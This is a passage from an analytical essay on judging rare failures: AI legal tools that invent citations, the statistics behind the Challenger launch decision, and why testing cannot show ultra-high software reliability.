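Companies that sell legal research tools try to prevent invented cases by having the software search a legal database first and pass the results to the model. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested this claim in a preregistered evaluation and found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4. In the published version (2025), LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65%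 of queries accurately and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool 42%.

The definition of a hallucination was broader here and included false statements about the law. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* recounts one example, in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. The article also notes that both companies have since released newer products, so the 17% and 33% figures apply to older ones, although people still quote them.

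Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a legal research test from October 2025, is more recent and has a human baseline. ChatGPT and three specialized legal products answered about 200 questions supplied by law firms. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any research tools they liked except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

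| Test | Unit | What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and Surani, 2024 | Query | Invented sources and false statements of law | 17% to 33% |
| Vals AI, 2025 | Question | Weighted score with partial credit | AI 74% to 78%, lawyers 69% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Citation | Case does not exist or name does not match | 1.23% for the best GPT-4o, 6.57% for GPT-5.1 |

The AI products beat the lawyers in the Vals AI test, but a score of 78% doesn't mean that 22% of the answers were wrong. Half of the score was for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 3. Someone whose answers are always right apart from minor errors gets 2 out of 3 on each, or 67% for accuracy. Someone who gives two perfect answers for every completely wrong one averages the same. The lawyers had a lower average but fewer zeros, which suggests that they had fewer complete failures. Some of the AI products'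 zeros came from technical faults that left no answer, and those do less harm than a confident wrong answer.

Vals AI also let companies withdraw their products before publication. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters do not appear in the results, so the test can't show whether their tools have improved since the Stanford study.

Liu and colleagues have no comparable human error rate for citations. Their checking software found more than ten citations that lawyers had got wrong in briefs written before 2022, but these were typing errors, not invented cases.

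### How fake citations get past review

The court cases are much better evidence of how these errors reach a judge than of how often they do. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found that seven quotations in a brief a lawyer had written with Anthropic's Claude were fabricated or misrepresented. According to The Straits Times, a law clerk had already caught other fake quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them. He then filed the new version without reading it.

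Specialized tools have caused the same problem. Vaquill reports that a lawyer in a case before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites another filing, which a federal court reviewed in October. Its author had copied legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These two cases are enough to show that lawyers who use specialized legal tools still need to check the output.

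A tool can still produce fake citations after a long run of good results, even if checking seems unnecessary by then. If a lawyer looks up 100 of a tool's citations and finds them all genuine, up to 3% of the tool's citations could still be fake by the rule of three. At that rate, a brief with 20 independent citations has a 46% chance of containing at least one fake.

Rarity also makes people worse at finding errors when they do look. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for target objects missed a far larger share of the targets when targets were rare. A similar effect in legal review would cancel some of the benefit of better AI. If 10% of a tool's citations are fake and a reviewer catches 90% of those, 1% of all citations are fakes that get through. If a better tool invents only 1%, but the reviewer now catches only half, 0.5% get through. The tool's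 rate of fake citations has fallen by a factor of ten, but the rate after review has only halved. If the reviewer stops checking the better tool's citations altogether, 1% get through, the same as with the worse tool.

How far the experiment applies to legal text is uncertain. A person searching an image can find the target by looking carefully, but a fake citation looks just like a real one. Charlotin told AFP that the only way to know a case exists is to check. A lawyer who routinely looks up every citation should find nearly all the invented cases, however rare they are. Rarity is more likely to affect whether lawyers bother to check, and whether they notice subtler errors that require sustained attention, such as a slightly altered quotation.

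The lawyer in the Louisiana case had just learned that his draft contained fake citations, so his case doesn't fit the explanation that repeated success made lawyers complacent. Other lawyers have told courts that they lacked the time to check. In *Mata*, the firm's limited research subscription made it difficult to find federal cases.

Software can do some of the checking, but it makes mistakes too. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 found 63% of the errors, and about 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. About a quarter of the citations in this test contained an error. Errors are presumably rarer in real briefs, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged passages there. Some false alarms occurred because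 the free case database that the agents searched is incomplete. People representing themselves have the same problem if they can't afford Westlaw. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) uses software more modestly, to point out omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of testimony for a person to verify.

### What an invented citation costs

Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a penalty or fee award of more than a dollar. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months. Other entries record only a warning. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite the fake citations because they were right on the merits. Their opponents and the court still have to spend time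 looking for cases that don't exist.

These penalties apply only to people who got caught. If 5% of unchecked briefs contained a fake citation and courts caught a quarter of them, a $3,000 penalty would cost a lawyer an average of $37.50 per unchecked brief. The working time needed to check 20 citations properly would usually cost more than that. At these invented rates, typical fines alone would be too small to make checking worthwhile, although a suspension or a six-figure award could easily change the calculation. Liu and colleagues report that some judges have already concluded that lighter sanctions don't deter people.

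## The Space Shuttle: 24 safe returns before the Challenger loss

Charlotin has found more than 2,000 court cases involving fake citations, but nobody knows how many filings they came from. NASA had the reverse problem with the Space Shuttle, because it knew how many flights there had been but had no losses to count. The first 24 flights, between April 1981 and January 1986, all brought their crews back safely. On the 25th, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

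With no losses in 24 flights, the 95% upper confidence bound on the loss rate is about 12% per flight.

### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

In 1981 NASA assured the public that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, Feynman pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

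An Air Force safety officer made a third kind of estimate by counting past failures of solid-fuel rockets, the type that helped lift the Shuttle off the pad. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two of these rockets, so its risk from them would be about twice as high.

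| Chance of loss per flight | Basis | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | Mature solid rockets, two per Shuttle | 38% |
| 1 in 50 | The same, built with great care | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | 99.98% |

All four estimates fit the record of 24 safe returns, which favored the managers' figure over the engineers' by only about 1.3 to 1. The accident then favored the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1, so the full record of 25 flights favored it by nearly 800 to 1.

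NASA officials rejected the comparison with other rockets because those had carried no people. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." NASA preferred engineering judgment, but that doesn't explain why its managers and engineers judged the risk so differently.

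The Shuttle's main engines show how much evidence there can be about the reliability of a system that has never had a disaster. They had failed seriously some 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that time and three in the second. At about 500 seconds per engine per mission, the 24 flights can account for only about 36,000 of those seconds, so most of the running must have been on test stands. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's managers put the figure at 1 in 100,000.

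### Erosion as a safety margin

The commission traced the accident to hot gas leaking through a joint between two segments of *Challenger*'s right-hand solid rocket. Workers assembled these joints at the launch site, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each one.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that made the rockets, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. But after the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring about 0.28 inches thick. When more damage followed, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable, according to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*.

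Officials based their reasoning on experiments in which engineers had cut pieces out of a ring to see when it would stop sealing. In one case, the erosion went a third as deep as a cut that would make the ring fail, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

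Surviving the damage was some evidence of safety, since O-rings that always failed when eroded would have destroyed an earlier Shuttle, but the evidence was weak. Feynman compared relying on it to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Seven earlier flights had damage in the type of joint that later failed on *Challenger*. All seven returned safely, but the chance that such damage would destroy a Shuttle could still have been as high as 35%.

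Nobody understood why some flights had more erosion than others, so nobody could say how bad it might get. In April 1985 the primary ring in another joint, near the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and failed, and only the backup held. A recent model had put the maximum possible loss at 0.070 inches, and a ring in a laboratory test had still sealed after losing 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, the project manager for the rockets, imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row.

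A count of safe returns includes this flight as a success, just like a flight with undamaged rings. NASA's tracking system lost information in a similar way. It kept following only anomalies outside the range of earlier flights, so a recurring problem could be dropped because it kept happening.

Failure counts also depend on how failure is defined. Blades in the main engines' turbopumps sometimes cracked, which US aviation rules treated as a failure. NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and Feynman noted that no engine had failed by that definition.

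### The flights left off the chart

The evening before the launch, engineers and managers at Thiokol and NASA held a conference call about the weather. The forecast put the joints at about 31°F. The coldest flight so far, in January 1985, had launched with its O-rings at 53°F, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below that. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reproduces much of the testimony about the call.

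Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had inspected the rings from the January 1985 flight. Gas had blown past two primary rings and turned the grease behind them black, "just like coal". He argued that cold made the rubber harder and slower to seal, like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Somebody objected that a flight at 75°F also had soot behind its rings. Boisjoly replied that there was much less soot on that flight, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

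Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour, then came back and recommended launching. They called the temperature data "not conclusive" in their message to NASA.

They had discussed data from only the seven flights with damage to these joints. Cherry's *Challenger* reproduces the chart, which shows the damaged flights spread from 53°F to 75°F in a rough U shape, with no obvious trend. People had left out the undamaged flights because they thought flights without damage couldn't help explain its cause.

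But every flight on a chart of damaged flights has damage, so the chart can't show whether damage is more common in the cold. It can show only whether the cold flights had more damaged rings than the warm ones, and with seven points, that comparison depends heavily on each point. Cherry asks whether people would have seen the trend if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights whose rings engineers could inspect. (The rockets from one flight were lost at sea.)

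| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F to 70°F | 2 | 8 |
| 72°F to 81°F | 1 | 8 |

All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff was chosen after looking at the data, but the pattern is clear once the undamaged flights are included.

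### The risk at 31°F

Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, used these 23 flights to estimate the danger in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which relates the probability $p$ of damage to the temperature $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+bt$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of damage, and the model assumes that each extra degree changes it by the same amount, $b$. In the simplest version, which counts each flight as either damaged or undamaged, the best fit to Simonoff's data is $a = 15.0$ and $b = -0.232$. A drop of ten degrees then multiplies the odds of damage by about ten. The predicted chance of damage is 9% at 75°F, 75% at 60°F and over 99.9% at 31°F.

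Damaged rings had not destroyed any earlier flights, so the chance of disaster was much lower than the chance of damage. Dalal and colleagues estimated that launching at 31°F carried at least a 13% risk of catastrophic failure in these joints. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced the risk to about 2%, still about 2,000 times the managers' figure for the whole Shuttle.

How can anyone estimate the risk of an event that had never happened? A worked example in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) does it by breaking the disaster into four steps. At 31°F, it puts the chance that hot gas erodes the primary ring in a given joint at 95%. In earlier flights, gas had blown past about 29% of eroded primary rings. When that happened, it had gone on to erode the backup ring in two cases out of seven, again about 29%. The last step, failure of an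 eroded backup ring, had never occurred. If $s$ is its probability, the risk across the six joints is

$$1-(1-0.95\times 0.292\times 0.286\times s)^6$$

The value of $s$ has to come from engineering knowledge, and the example leaves it open. The same model puts the chance of erosion at 60°F at about 13% per joint, so the risk at both temperatures can be worked out for different values of $s$:

| Chance that an eroded backup ring fails | Risk of disaster at 31°F | At 60°F |
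|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 22% | 3% |
| 100% | 39% | 6% |

Counting only losses gives zero in 24 flights and an upper bound of 12% on the chance of loss per flight, regardless of the temperature at launch. Near misses give evidence about the first three steps towards a loss, and temperature records show that the first step was far more likely in cold weather.

These estimates are still very uncertain. The launch was 22 degrees colder than any earlier one, so there were no flight data to check whether the model's straight line continued that far. Even if it did, the 90% interval for erosion at 31°F runs from 50% to 100%. With $s$ at 25%, the interval for the risk of disaster runs from 1% to 12%.

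The example also assumes that cold affects only the first step, because the data show no significant effect on the later ones. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that cold had no effect on them. Boisjoly's main worry was that cold rings would seal too slowly, which could make the later steps more likely too. If he was right, the figures for 31°F are too low.

### Judging the decision in hindsight

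Dalal and colleagues knew which part had failed and what the weather had been. In 1985 there were other possible causes of O-ring damage to consider. NASA had raised the air pressure in its leak tests of the joints from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, and damage had become more frequent afterwards. Someone who checks enough possible causes against 23 flights will eventually find one that fits by chance.

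This objection is weak for temperature, because Thiokol had identified it as a factor before the accident. Thiokol said in its briefing after the January 1985 flight that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by", and the conference call was almost entirely about temperature. In the National Academies' model, which also includes leak-test pressure, temperature has a significant effect but pressure does not.

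The launch was reckless even though nobody could have proved that the joint would fail. Five of *Challenger*'s six joints held, and Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearings that a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Even if the risk was 13%, *Challenger* had about a seven in eight chance of surviving it. A safe return would have made the managers seem right, but the launch would have been just as reckless.

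But it was wrong to require proof of failure. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that the company normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening he felt he had to show that they weren't, and he couldn't. By that standard, a launch with a known 13% risk of disaster would have gone ahead.

NASA's managers also had a practical reason to resist. A minimum of 53°F would have applied to later launches too, and a commission interviewer quoted Mulloy as saying they might not be able to launch until April. Such a delay would have mattered, but much less than a one-in-eight chance of losing a crew.

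It would be unfair to blame only the people who wanted to launch. The engineers who argued for a delay hadn't plotted the undamaged flights either, and they had only a few hours to prepare their charts. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, but it made that judgment in hindsight. It is fairer to criticize the failure to compare flights with and without damage, because NASA and Thiokol already had the data, and omitting the comparison would have been a mistake even if *Challenger* had landed safely.

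### Two losses in 135 missions

The Shuttle made 135 flights by the time it retired in 2011 and lost two crews, the second when *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003. The loss rate was 1.5%, or 1 in 68, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 5%. The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 is well inside that interval. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

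The average is a poor guide to any particular flight, because the Shuttle and the way NASA used it kept changing. After 30 years of flights, NASA's safety staff estimated what the risk had been at important points in the program, starting with the first launch. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) reports that the risk moved in steps instead of declining smoothly, and sometimes rose, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance. About a dozen years after the first launch, NASA had estimated the risk to be many times lower than these retrospective estimates.

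After *Challenger*, NASA looked harder for warnings in flights that had ended safely. The National Academy of Engineering's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004) describes how, in 1988, the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some astronauts were worried about the tiles that protected the Shuttle from the heat of re-entry, which led to a study of the risk. *Columbia* broke up because foam from its fuel tank had punched a hole in the heat protection on its wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, all of which landed safely.

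## Flight-control software: the limits of testing

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The usual target for an airliner's most critical equipment is far stricter than that record, at fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. Nobody can test a system for a billion hours before it enters service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence a shorter test can justify, and concluded that no existing method could show in advance that complex software met such a target.

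The target is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that only just met the target would have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

### Faults that are there from the start

Mechanical parts wear out, corrode and crack. Engineers can run many copies of a part to failure, measure how long they last and design the next one to be stronger than it needs to be. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program doesn't wear out and its faults are there from the beginning, so in one sense it is simply correct or incorrect. It still has a failure rate in use, because nobody knows when a situation will trigger one of its faults. That rate depends on both the program and how people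 use it.

Software also lacks the safety margins that engineers rely on elsewhere. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will hold 40, but a program that handles the inputs 40 and 50 correctly may still fail at 45. Passing unusually harsh tests is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability for a program than for a bridge.

### Diminishing returns from debugging

Testing does make software more reliable if programmers fix the faults it reveals. A reliability growth model uses the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system:

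| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. If that pattern continued, increasing the mean time to failure tenfold from there would take about 80 times as much testing.

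The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Once programmers fix those, the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If even one fault that rare had a catastrophic effect, the rate of catastrophic failure would still be more than twenty times the airliner target.

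Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit on how bad the remaining faults can be. Suppose a fault shows itself at a rate of $r$ per hour, and programmers fix it perfectly the first time it does. After $t$ hours of testing, the chance that it is still there is $e^{-rt}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is $re^{-rt}$. This is largest when $r = 1/t$, because testing has probably exposed faults with a much higher rate, and faults with a much lower rate hardly matter. A program that started with $N$ faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

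$$\frac{N}{et}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Even with only one fault, it would take about 370 million hours of testing, or 42,000 years, to bring this limit down to one failure in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion from an experiment with six programs. They fitted a curve to each program's failure rate as programmers removed its bugs, then extended the curve to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. By this estimate, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The curves extend far beyond the data, so these numbers show only that the target is far out of reach.

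### A billion hours without a failure

Suppose the testers have fixed every fault they found, and the final version has now run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini assume that it has a constant failure rate $\lambda$, so its chance of surviving that long was $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they treat every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and averaging over it gives the chance of surviving another $t$ hours:

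$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion, which is about 114,000 years. A 90% chance of getting through the 100 million hours that a fleet might fly would take 900 million hours of testing. (By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion.)

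Testing many copies at once would help, but not enough. Butler and Finelli calculate that even 10,000 copies of a system that fails once in ten billion hours would have to run for 114 years, on average, before one of them failed.

Computers have become much faster since then, and in their 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that testers can now simulate very long periods of operation. The main doubt is then about the simulation. A billion simulated hours prove little if the simulator never produces the situation that triggers the fault, or if the checking software doesn't recognize the output as wrong.

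Testing can show reliability much more easily for systems that rarely have to act. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare an airliner with a nuclear reactor's protection system, which might have to act 60 times in 30 years. If the protection system fails on one demand in 1,000, it has a 94% chance of getting through all 60, and about 3,000 tests without a failure could support the claim that it is that reliable. The aircraft of one airliner model might together make 3.6 million flights, and a critical system that failed once in ten million flights would have only a 70% chance of getting through them all without failing.

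### Are the assumptions too pessimistic?

An observer usually knows something about a program before testing it, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that treating every failure rate as equally plausible is unrealistic. They therefore also consider an observer with prior beliefs who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the observer must already give the program a 46% chance before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

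Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute the assumption that software fails at a constant rate. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. Programs also store information between runs, so one that counts its runs in a 16-bit counter could work 65,535 times and fail on the next run.

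These examples are a good reason to distrust a long failure-free run. Demonstrating the billion-hour target already takes an impossible amount of testing under the constant-rate model, and if the failure rate can suddenly jump, even a billion clean hours might not be enough. Bertolino and Strigini reduce the problem by treating a whole flight as one use, since failures on separate flights are more likely to be independent than failures a second apart. This wouldn't help with the leap-year fault, which would affect every aircraft on the same day.

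### Good methods and earlier products

If testing isn't enough, a developer can point to the methods that produced the software. Suppose a company has used the same method on $n$ projects, and every product met its reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who started with no idea how well the method works should give the next project a chance of success of

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

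After ten successes, the probability that the next product will meet its target is 92%, which still leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it will miss. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project is like the old ones and that we know all ten products met a target too strict to verify by testing.

Experience with similar products has the same limits, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that turns the pilot's movements into electronic commands. An earlier record can also mislead. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a seemingly small change in conditions from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on the software. Bertolino and Strigini describe the fault in Ariane 5's guidance system as certain to destroy the mission, so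 a single realistic test would have revealed it.

Making only small changes to a trusted product is safer. Engineers can improve its weakest part, leave the product in service long enough to collect a convincing record and then improve the next part. But a change to one part of a program can affect other parts in unexpected ways. There is evidence that some large systems eventually stop getting more reliable, because each repair is as likely to add a serious fault as to remove one.

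### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which testing can't. Littlewood and Strigini thought better techniques could greatly reduce the risk of errors in proofs. Their more basic concern was that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. The same problem arises with Lean, where a valid proof can settle the wrong version of an Erdős problem.

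Daniels and Tudor describe several accidents in which the software did exactly what its written requirements specified. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the requirements caused the software to push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. A proof that the program met its requirements would not have prevented either crash.

Formal methods have improved since 1993, and Daniels and Tudor want developers to use them wherever practicable. They cite a trial on automotive software containing 48 planted errors. Manual review and two software tools each found all 48, and one of the tools, made by Tudor's company, also found a 49th that nobody had planted. That tool took 60% to 80% less time. This is good evidence that the tool saves work, but finding 48 errors out of 48 is compatible with missing up to 6% of such errors. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody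 was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers often protect against hardware failures by installing several copies of a component. Extra copies of a program don't protect against its faults, because every copy has them. Separate teams can instead write different versions, and the system can use the output that the majority produce.

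Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same run is about three in a trillion. At one run per second, that gives about a one-in-100-million chance of failure per hour. Without independence, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 such versions, all based on the same requirements, on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent versions would have, a result significant at the 99% level.

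Separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs because their programmers make similar mistakes. This can also happen when the programmers make mistakes independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on 7% of the hard inputs and none of the others. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail on about 5 inputs in 10 million. Because the failures are concentrated in the hard inputs, both versions fail on about 5 in 100,000, which is 100 times as often.

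Using several versions still helped. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton, who estimated from the same experiment that a three-version system would be five to nine times as reliable as a single version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been several hundred times as reliable.

Running the versions for a long time without seeing a shared failure doesn't confirm that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Someone who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

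The same caution applies when one AI model checks another. Models trained on much of the same text may well make mistakes on the same cases. In the earlier example of an imperfect proof checker, adding a second checker that accepted half of the incorrect proofs the first one accepted would raise the share of correct results from 29% to only 45%, compared with 89% if the two checkers' mistakes were independent.

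### Starting from a chance of perfection

In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, the engineers who approve critical software often think of an extra check as raising the chance that the software has no dangerous faults at all, rather than as showing that it has a particular failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine a belief about that chance with test results. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

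Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no faults. The system then handles 1,000 demands without failing, and the demands are independent and typical of real use. If it does have faults, let $q$ be its probability of failure on each demand. A faulty system passes the test with probability $(1-q)^{1000}$, and a fault-free one always passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure on the next demand is

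$$\frac{0.1\,q\,(1-q)^{1000}}{0.9+0.1\,(1-q)^{1000}}$$

The assessor doesn't know $q$, so the calculation uses whichever value gives the worst result:

| Failure probability if the system is faulty | Probability of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 in 100,000 |

The system would almost certainly have failed during the test if $q$ were 1 in 100, and would be very unlikely to fail next time if $q$ were 1 in a million. The worst value of $q$ is about 1 in 960, which gives a probability of about 4 in 100,000 that the system fails next time. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves that spreading the 10% over several values of $q$ can't make this probability higher.

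An assessor who considered every failure probability equally plausible beforehand would estimate it at about 1 in 1,000 from the same test. Being 90% confident beforehand that the system has no faults makes the estimate about 25 times lower. The difference is even bigger over a long period: the first assessor would give the system about a 0.1% chance of handling another million demands without failure, while the confident one must give it at least a 90% chance.

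### What could justify the 90%?

The answer depends heavily on the starting belief. With 50% confidence that the system has no faults, the worst case after the same test is about 28 in 100,000, compared with about 0.4 in 100,000 at 99% confidence. An assessor can therefore make a system look much safer by choosing a high starting confidence, without any further evidence.

Bertolino and Strigini think a 90% claim is plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, if people have checked it thoroughly. It may also be plausible for one kind of failure in a larger program, if there is a formal proof that it can't happen. They consider it hopeless for most large commercial programs, such as word processors. It would be equally hopeless for a general-purpose language model, which is already known to make mistakes.

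A company's record could also support confidence in its next product. By the formula for past projects, eight fault-free products in a row would justify 90% confidence that the ninth is fault-free, if the projects were similar. But a product that has never failed may still contain faults that rarely cause failures. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest adjusting the calculation by treating such products as either fault-free or very close to it.

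Expert opinion is a weaker basis for judging reliability. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people such as weather forecasters learn to judge probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right. An expert on critical software sees few products and may never learn their true failure rates.

Even a justified 90% leaves a 10% chance that the system is faulty, with no limit on how often it might fail. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, but 10% have a chance of one in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model then faces a risk of about

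$$0.9\times10^{-7}+0.1\times10^{-2}\approx10^{-3}$$

The risk of an accident is one in 1,000, almost entirely because the safety claim might be wrong. If the model completes 1,000 flights without an accident, its estimated risk falls to about 1.5 in ten million, because a bad model would almost certainly have crashed by then. But the chance of an accident during those flights was 10%.

A fallback argument can reduce the initial risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000 if strong evidence shows that even a faulty model would crash no more than once in 10,000 flights. A test of realistic length can provide evidence for such a limit, even though it can't show that the model meets the main target.

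A chance of perfection can also make redundancy easier to assess. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, explains a result by Littlewood and Rushby about a system that fails only if both of its programs fail. One program is complex and fails on 1 in 10,000 demands. The other is simple and has a 10% chance of containing any faults. The probability that the system fails on a demand is then at most

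$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times0.1=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Multiplying two programs' failure probabilities to estimate how often both fail would be wrong, because an input that causes one to fail may also be hard for the other. But whether the simpler program contains a fault doesn't depend on which input arrives, so it is valid to multiply the probability that it contains a fault by the other program's failure probability, if both are known.

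### Repairs and new versions

A test record applies to the software version tested. A repair may remove the known fault but introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. Daniels and Tudor say that testing should restart after any change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results.

Throwing away the whole record may be too strict for a tiny change, but keeping all of it requires a lot of confidence in the repair. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, calculate how much of the old system's record carries over. If the old version's failure probability per demand is known to be $p$, and an assessor has confidence $c$ that the new version is no worse, the worst-case failure probability of the new version is

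$$1-(1-p)\,c$$

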